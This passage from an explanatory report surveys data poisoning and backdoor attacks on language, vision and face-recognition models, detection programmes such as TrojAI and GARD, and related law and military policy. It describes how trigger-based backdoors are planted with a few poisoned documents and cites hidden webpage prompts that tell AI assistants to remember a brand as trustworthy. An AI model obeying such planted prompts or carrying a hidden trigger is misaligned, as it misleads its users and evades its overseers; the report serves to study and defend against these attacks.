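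The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, presents this work as a demonstration that attackers can steer large language models. But the model that Carlini and colleagues trained on poisoned data was an image model, and in the Wikipedia study they only measured when other people made edits.

### Why 250 documents matter more than 0.1%

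The best evidence about language models comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and gave the larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each collection of training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

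After training on data that included 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

Earlier researchers had described how much an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 0.1% would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. Larger models would be safer if attackers had to poison a fixed percentage, because few could place that much text. But if 250 documents are enough for a model of any size, collecting more training text does not make the attack harder, and it gives the attacker more places to put the documents.

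Spot checks are also very unlikely to find a small, fixed number of poisoned documents in a large collection. If ordinary documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the largest collection holds about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. It also held when they fine-tuned models to answer harmful questions, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This matters to companies that fine-tune outside models, because a few poisoned examples could still be effective among many clean ones.

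The experiments did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training survives the safety training that commercial models receive afterwards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made the model switch languages. Producing gibberish and switching languages are also simple behaviours, and a more complicated one may take more poisoned examples.

### Whether a fixed number is enough for pictures

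Nobody has established the same rule for vision models. The nearest evidence comes from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), in which Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on captioned pictures from the web. To have one particular photograph misclassified, they added copies of it with captions for the wrong object. This worked 40% of the time with three copies among 3 million pictures, and 20% of the time with 15 copies among 15 million.

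If success depended only on the number of copies, 15 should have done better than three. The result is weak evidence against that idea, because the two collections differed in more than size and each success rate comes from only 32 attempts. Carlini and Terzis read it as a sign that a collection five times larger is not much harder to poison. A backdoor that works on any picture required more manipulated pictures. It succeeded half the time with 300 marked pictures among 3 million, or 0.01%.

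The evidence on faces is no clearer about whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned pictures or a fixed percentage. Chen and colleagues in 2017 and Wenger and colleagues in 2020 used roughly similar numbers of poisoned pictures in collections of very different sizes. That would fit a fixed number, but the experiments are hard to compare because one team pasted glasses onto its pictures and the other photographed real objects. Le Roux and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate until their attack failed, but this reduced both the number and the percentage, so the result cannot show which mattered. They suspect that the extractor forgets the trigger between appearances. If so, the same number of poisoned pictures would have less effect in a larger collection.

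Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical reason for caution. They ask how strong a trigger has to be, in the sense of how far it changes the picture, when only a small share of the training data carries it. For a simple model that cannot learn new features of the data, the required strength α rises as the poisoned share π falls:

α ∝ π^(−1/2)

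For a model that does learn features, as modern networks do, the increase is slower:

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If an attacker adds the same number of pictures while the clean collection grows twentyfold, the attacker's share of the data falls to about a twentieth of what it was. The trigger then has to be about 4.5 times stronger (the square root of 20) for the simple model and 2.1 times stronger for the one that learns features. The same number of pictures might still be enough, but the trigger would be easier to see. An attacker has more room to strengthen a faint pattern than a bright pair of glasses, which can hardly get much brighter.

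The formulas come from a model with a single artificial neuron. Seddik and Seddik also tested small networks on images of handwritten digits, clothes and tiny colour photographs, but not faces. In those tests, feature learning did allow weaker triggers. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) argues that one poisoned example can be enough to backdoor some simple models. Neither result gives a number that the owner of a face-recognition system could rely on.

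### What anyone has confirmed

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already used their method by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million pictures, they found one such domain with more than ten pictures. It belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements on it.

They found no such domain in LAION-400M, but the search was harder. About 183 million pictures had changed since the list appeared, mostly for harmless reasons as far as they could tell, and they could inspect only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but a careful attacker who bought a few small websites could easily have escaped their notice.

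*CleanCLIP* depends on this finding. Its defence includes training on Conceptual Captions, and the paper assumes that the copy downloaded in January 2022 was clean. At the prices that Carlini and colleagues recorded in July 2023, US$1,000 would have bought control of over 2,600 of its pictures, more than the 1,500 poisoned in *CleanCLIP*'s own tests. The assumption is probably right, since the search turned up only advertisements.

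Outside computer vision, the best-known case of poisoning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse within a day of its launch in 2016. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which practitioners reported cases of poisoning, but add that such surveys have found few AI security incidents overall. People who post photographs altered with Fawkes are presumably poisoning some face-recognition data, but nobody has documented the effect on a particular company's model.

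Vendor surveys make the threat look far greater. Muncaster (2025), in *The state of information security report 2025*, written for the compliance software company IO, reports that 26% of organisations had experienced data poisoning in the previous year. The figure comes from a market research firm's survey of 3,001 people who work in information security in Britain and the United States. Infosecurity Magazine ran it under the headline *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*, and SC Media, in *AI data poisoning prevalence examined* (2025), took it as a sign that poisoning is more common than people had thought.

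Respondents were asked which types of incident their business had experienced, but not how anyone had discovered the poisoning, which model it affected or what the model then did wrong. Respondents who had blocked a suspicious upload, found bad data in a spreadsheet or seen a chatbot repeat a false web page might all have ticked the same box. The 26% is higher than the survey's 19% for ransomware, even though ransomware displays a message on the victim's screen and a good backdoor leaves the model's accuracy unchanged.

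Another answer in the same survey suggests that respondents read the questions loosely. Of those surveyed, 71% said their organisation had been fined in the past year for a data breach or for violating data-protection rules, which would be more than 2,100 organisations. Britain's data-protection regulator announces at most a few dozen fines in a typical year. The survey does show that security staff have heard of data poisoning and worry about it.

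The word "poisoning" also causes confusion. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* discusses the 250 documents and then what Microsoft calls "AI recommendation poisoning". Microsoft found 50 examples, from 31 companies, of prompts hidden behind buttons that offer an AI summary of a page. These prompts instruct the reader's AI assistant to remember a brand as trustworthy. They manipulate what a finished model reads but do not change its training data, so this attack is closer to the sign on the roof than to the poisoned landing pad.

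### Which defence fits which attacker

An insider, a supplier, a stranger on the web and a member of a drone fleet can each change something different, so a defence against one may do nothing against another.

| Attacker | What he can change | Defence that fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Pictures, labels and perhaps the checks on them | Have someone else approve changes, run the training and compare the data with an untouched copy | Colleagues work together, or the company bought the model |
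| Supplier | The whole model | Search the finished model for triggers, or train it further on trusted pictures | The trigger is large or works only on certain people, or retraining leaves it intact |
| Stranger on the web | Pictures at listed addresses, but not their captions | Verify checksums or keep a fixed copy of the pictures | The picture was already poisoned when the maintainer listed it |
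| Member of a drone fleet | Updates to the shared model | Protect each drone's key, limit the size of updates and filter them | The attacker shapes his updates to pass the filter |

Checksums need the fewest resources of these defences and are the most precise. Maintainers added them to six of the affected datasets after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. But checksums also reject pictures with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Websites had resized or recompressed most of the others. A looser check that accepts similar-looking pictures would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to pass it.

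A developer who can't verify the pictures can change how the model trains on them. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) proposes keeping a changing pool of captions and matching pictures with similar captions from the pool instead of always using their own. This makes the model less likely to associate a poisoned picture with its false caption. The method suits captioned web pictures better than face datasets, where a similar name belongs to a different person.

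The survey by Grosse and colleagues has no figures for fleets, and the drone studies described earlier assume that the attacker already has inside access or holds a stolen key. An operator who trains a single model on the ground from the company's own footage doesn't face the fleet attack.

A company that buys its face extractor and enrols its own staff has no training pictures to filter. It can ask the supplier where the faces came from and whether anyone verified the downloads. It can also test the model with people in glasses, hats and masks, and require a second person to be present whenever a face is enrolled.

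## Government programmes and rules built on these scenarios

Governments have funded defences against data poisoning since 2019, and the European Union addresses it in law, although few companies give outsiders access to their training data and researchers have confirmed hardly any real cases. TrojAI, the largest US research programme on backdoors, started from the scenario in which a yellow note on a stop sign triggers a backdoor.

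### The stop sign becomes a test

TrojAI belonged to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In December 2018, Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* quoted a draft in which officials called the crowdsourced datasets behind modern AI "impractical to clean or monitor". The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* followed in May 2019. It opens with the attack from *BadNets* and adds a self-driving car that runs through the marked stop sign.

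IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* also gives a military example. A model distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, and a backdoor makes it treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. IARPA explains that a trigger has to be rare in normal use or appear only when the attacker wants it to. Ordinary military patches don't meet this condition because soldiers commonly wear them, so a buyer who tried the model on ordinary pictures of soldiers would see it fail. The attacker would need an unusual patch that his own troops put on later.

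In the announcement, the U.S. Army Research Office acknowledged that securing and cleaning the training data were the obvious defences, but excluded both from the programme. A dataset may contain a billion examples, many developers adapt a public model, and others buy a finished one, so the office wanted software that inspects only the finished model. Given the model's code, design and weights, and perhaps a few clean pictures, the software had to calculate the probability that the model contained a backdoor, without human help.

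For the first stage, the organisers planned to publish about 1,000 practice models, half of them with backdoors, and to disclose the triggers. The software would then have 24 hours to examine 100 hidden models, about 15 minutes each. Every model sorted pictures into five classes. The trigger was a single-colour polygon covering 2% to 25% of the object. A standard sticky note covers about 1.2% of a common 30-inch American stop sign, so the note in the scenario would have been too small for the test. The minimum size helped to separate planted triggers from a model's accidental weaknesses, but it did not necessarily make the task easier, because searches like Neural Cleanse have more trouble with large triggers.

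The US standards institute NIST ran the tests. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, its team pasted objects such as traffic signs onto street scenes, added a polygon as the trigger and changed the label. Later triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour, and some were filters that tinted the whole picture. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger could make a model miss the object it marked. For example, one model found every zebra in a picture except the one with the patch. In another picture, the trigger lay on a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art.

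These later tests are closer to the surveillance and drone scenarios, because a detector that misses a marked zebra could also miss a marked vehicle. Across the programme, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors, but no round dealt specifically with face recognition or drone landing.

### How well the detectors did

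IARPA originally scored each answer with the log score:

−[y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability the software gives that a model has a backdoor, and y is 1 if the model has one and 0 if it is clean. A perfect answer scores 0, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.693. The goal for a stage with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models was half that, or 0.347. Software would reach it by giving the right answer a probability of about 71% every time.

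The formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a team gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor, the penalty is 2.3 points. It rises to 4.6 at 99% and is infinite at 100%. The teams soon learned to cap their probabilities, which improved their scores without helping them tell backdoored models from clean ones. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.

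The results below come from one team's method, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights.

| Type of model | ROC-AUC | Log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection in pictures | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 |
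| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The only vision task in the table has one of the two weakest results. Its log score of 0.64 is barely better than the score from answering 0.5 every time. In the third malware round, doing the same would have scored better than the detector, although the detector ranked the models better than chance.

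The programme may have got better results on images from the other main approach, which reconstructs the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. The TrojAI final report calls this approach arguably the most successful in the competition. Reconstructing the trigger needs much more computing power.

A buyer would also face far fewer backdoors than the teams did. The 2019 announcement described planned stages in which only 2% of the models would have backdoors, but about half of the models in the final collection had them. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. If half of 1,000 models have backdoors, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only 2% do, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, although its ROC-AUC is the same.

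The detectors also tended to overfit to the practice models in a particular round, and changes in how a model was trained could make them less accurate. Methods developed for images often failed on text. Later rounds supplied far fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, and most teams adapted. But four detectors that had scored perfectly in a language-model round did much worse on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the weakest did no better than guessing. Such triggers may still be good enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

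In its last year, the programme also tested whether software could repair a model. It multiplied the share of the backdoor removed by the share of ordinary accuracy kept:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. On a late-2024 leaderboard for repairing language models, the best entry scored 0.52, and an entry named after NIST's sample code for participants scored 0.45. The programme concluded that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely and be sure it is gone.

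### The buyer and the owner of the database

TrojAI's defender resembles the customer in *BadNets*, who never sees the model being trained. This position is realistic, since nearly half of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed adapted models made by others.

Popular stories about poisoned data usually involve a different scenario, in which somebody breaks into an army's photo database or an employee mislabels the pictures for the office door. The victim owns the training data and can inspect it. If the target's folder contains strangers' faces, a defender who opens it has much better evidence than one who has only the model's weights. TrojAI's results therefore can't be used to estimate how hard it would be for a database owner to detect poisoned data, and the programme was not designed to measure this.

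Inspecting the finished model can still help an owner who distrusts his own data team, because a dishonest employee cannot easily interfere with a test that another department runs. The triggers that worked on only one class are also relevant to the example of the wanted man in the ball cap, who wants the cap to work only for him.

### Two programmes at DARPA

In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started its own programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which covered both input attacks and poisoning. GARD's public test software, Armory, includes poisoned pictures of traffic signs and simulated street scenes in which an attacker places a printed patch. In the poisoning tests, the defender can filter the training pictures before the model learns from them, which fits the corrupted-database scenario much better than TrojAI does. Armory measures accuracy on ordinary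 pictures and how often the attack succeeds. The tests are simulations, and a defence that filters pictures of traffic signs well may not work on faces.

In 2025, DARPA followed with SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. It aims to build a team that attacks the military's own AI-equipped ground vehicles and aircraft with poisoned data, physical patches and model theft. This is a sound approach because laboratories have demonstrated all of these attacks, but their results do not show how a complete system would perform in the field. Such a team could settle questions that the landing-pad study left open, such as whether the aircraft's other sensors correct a misread pad.

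### A legal duty with large gaps

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause errors. The article does not set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe a test, which leaves much to technical standards. In support of these requirements, the preamble describes how attackers could exploit training data or trained models, but it cites no incident.

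These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 15 does not cover most of the scenarios that involve poisoning. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover an army's surveillance cameras, though it would normally cover a police force's. The high-risk category for biometrics excludes systems that only confirm a person's identity, and the preamble gives access to premises as an example. Article 15 would therefore not usually apply to the office door or to a face check like the one on the Shanghai tax platform. Civil drones mostly come under EU aviation law, which has to take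 the Act's requirements into account but does not apply Article 15 directly.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues provides common terms and lists the known defences with their weaknesses, but it imposes no duties. Most of its evidence comes from research papers, and it contains no estimates of how often each attack happens. A company could reasonably use it to check for anything it has overlooked, but it gives little help in deciding what to spend money on first.

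The most practical advice is in an information sheet on AI data security that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends recording where data comes from, verifying it with checksums and digital signatures, encrypting it, and controlling access. Its discussion of poisoning draws on research by Carlini and colleagues into expired web domains and Wikipedia edits. That research found a weakness but no real attack. The recommended measures address that weakness, and most also protect against accidents and ordinary theft.

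Those who repeat the evidence tend to overstate it. ExecutiveGov mentions the sheet in an article promoting a defence conference, and writes that an attacker need only post 250 poisoned documents online to plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size". Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data in their experiments, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters. An attacker who posts documents online still has to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. ExecutiveGov also claims that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 "mandates" resilient AI systems in national security, but the plan is a policy statement, not a regulation.

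### Scenarios for generals and diplomats

In April 2026, the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli think tank, published *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a broad warning produced with support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry. The primer describes target-recognition models that overlook enemy forces or mistake friendly troops for enemies. It also warns that a few compromised vehicles could upload false data and mislead a whole fleet's navigation model, much like the malicious drones described earlier. In another scenario, a poisoned satellite classifier could distort assessments for months because neither people nor other sensors can check what it reports. The claim that such checks are impossible goes too far, because an analyst can look at a satellite picture and another satellite can photograph the same place, although nobody can do this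 for every picture.

Some of the evidence does not fit the scenarios. Hershkovitz uses a sticker on a stop sign to show how a trigger can activate "latent poisoning", but the study he cites, by Eykholt and colleagues, fooled models that nobody had poisoned. He does add that such a sticker may exploit a model that is merely brittle. The TrojAI announcement cites the same study as an example of an input attack. The difference matters to an army choosing a defence, because clean training data would not have stopped the attack in that study.

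The passages on target recognition and aviation both cite, among other sources, FedScoop's article about the Army's grant to Duke, which includes the ball cap example. The article contains no evidence that anyone has poisoned a targeting system or an air-traffic model.

The primer presents four cases as prominent real-world examples: the chatbot Tay; the Pravda network, which spreads pro-Russian material that AI systems may pick up; the work on Wikipedia and LAION, in which researchers measured what an attacker could do; and a research study that poisoned data for calculating doses of the blood thinner warfarin. None involves a backdoor in a deployed vision system.

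Hershkovitz's recommendations are stronger than his examples. He wants agencies to check the origin and integrity of data when a dataset is first assembled, rather than when a model is ready for use. He also proposes exercises in which analysts receive plausible but false output from an AI system, and procedures for continuing work when they no longer trust the system. Both would be just as useful if the system failed because of fog or a software bug.

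For the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the research organisation RAND studied attacks on AI used in armed forces and critical infrastructure. It used five scenarios to examine how such attacks could affect relations between rival states. One of its main concerns is uncertainty about what caused an error. Suppose a drone hits the wrong vehicle during a border crisis. Its model may have failed by itself, or an enemy may have caused the error, and a government that guesses wrongly could retaliate against a country that did nothing. The danger increases when conventional and nuclear forces share communication systems, because an attack on one could look like an attack on the other.

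RAND recommends fallback options for military AI, reviews after serious incidents, more information sharing between allies, and communication channels between rivals. A crash recorder such as Georgia Tech's FIRA would help with the reviews.

RAND also found that perceived weakness alone can damage the credibility of a country's defences. Hershkovitz similarly says that commanders may slow down or abandon AI tools because they suspect poisoning. An enemy could therefore achieve part of the effect of a real backdoor by falsely claiming to have planted one. Governments that publish frightening scenarios without saying how likely they are may make this bluff easier.

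### Whether to act before an attack

Military secrecy is a good reason not to wait for public evidence of backdoors. An army that found one in its targeting software would be unlikely to announce it, and the attacker would have no reason to either. The lack of published cases is therefore weaker evidence about military systems than about commercial ones. The trigger for a backdoor might also not appear until the first days of a war.

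But this argument cannot show that the threat is large. One would expect nobody to find a backdoor whether backdoors were well hidden or did not exist. The TrojAI teams ran their detectors on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack, but this is only weak reassurance because the detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar models. The TrojAI final report acknowledges that hidden triggers are not currently being found in the wild, although its summary opens by calling the threat "real and strategic".

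Another reason to start early is that research takes years and armies often keep equipment for decades. More than seven years passed between TrojAI's draft announcement and its final report. A government that begins its research after the first attack may have to fly vulnerable aircraft for years. But early research can prepare for the wrong technology. TrojAI began with coloured polygons on small pictures. By the end, the programme described large language models as a security crisis and considered the traditional detection methods obsolete for them.

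The possibility of irreversible harm can justify spending money to guard against an unlikely event. In an invented example, a defence costs US$10 million and halves the chance of an accident that would cost US$2 billion. The defence pays for itself if the chance of the accident without it is above 1%. Supporters and critics of early action can agree on this calculation and still disagree about the defence, because nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. Deaths and the risk of war are also hard to value in dollars.

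The argument against early action is that the same money and staff could stop attacks that are already happening. Criminals have been fooling face checks with prepared videos since 2018, and banks can measure the losses. The incidents in TrojAI's own account also call for other defences, because a search for triggers would have prevented none of them. Attackers have put models containing malicious code into public repositories, and security researchers have broken into the cloud services where companies keep their models. Most of the insiders mentioned in the account allegedly stole trade secrets. The closest case to sabotage involved an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who reportedly interfered with a model's training by changing code.

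The two sides disagree less about some measures than others. Access controls, checksums and an untouched copy of the training data are fairly cheap, and they also help against theft and honest mistakes. A second sensor on a drone is useful in bad weather as well as during an attack. Governments have good reason to require these measures now. Specialised backdoor detectors are worth funding as research, especially for military systems that will stay in service for decades. Requiring every buyer to use one would be premature while the detectors raise so many false alarms. A bank that still accepts video from a virtual camera should fix that first.
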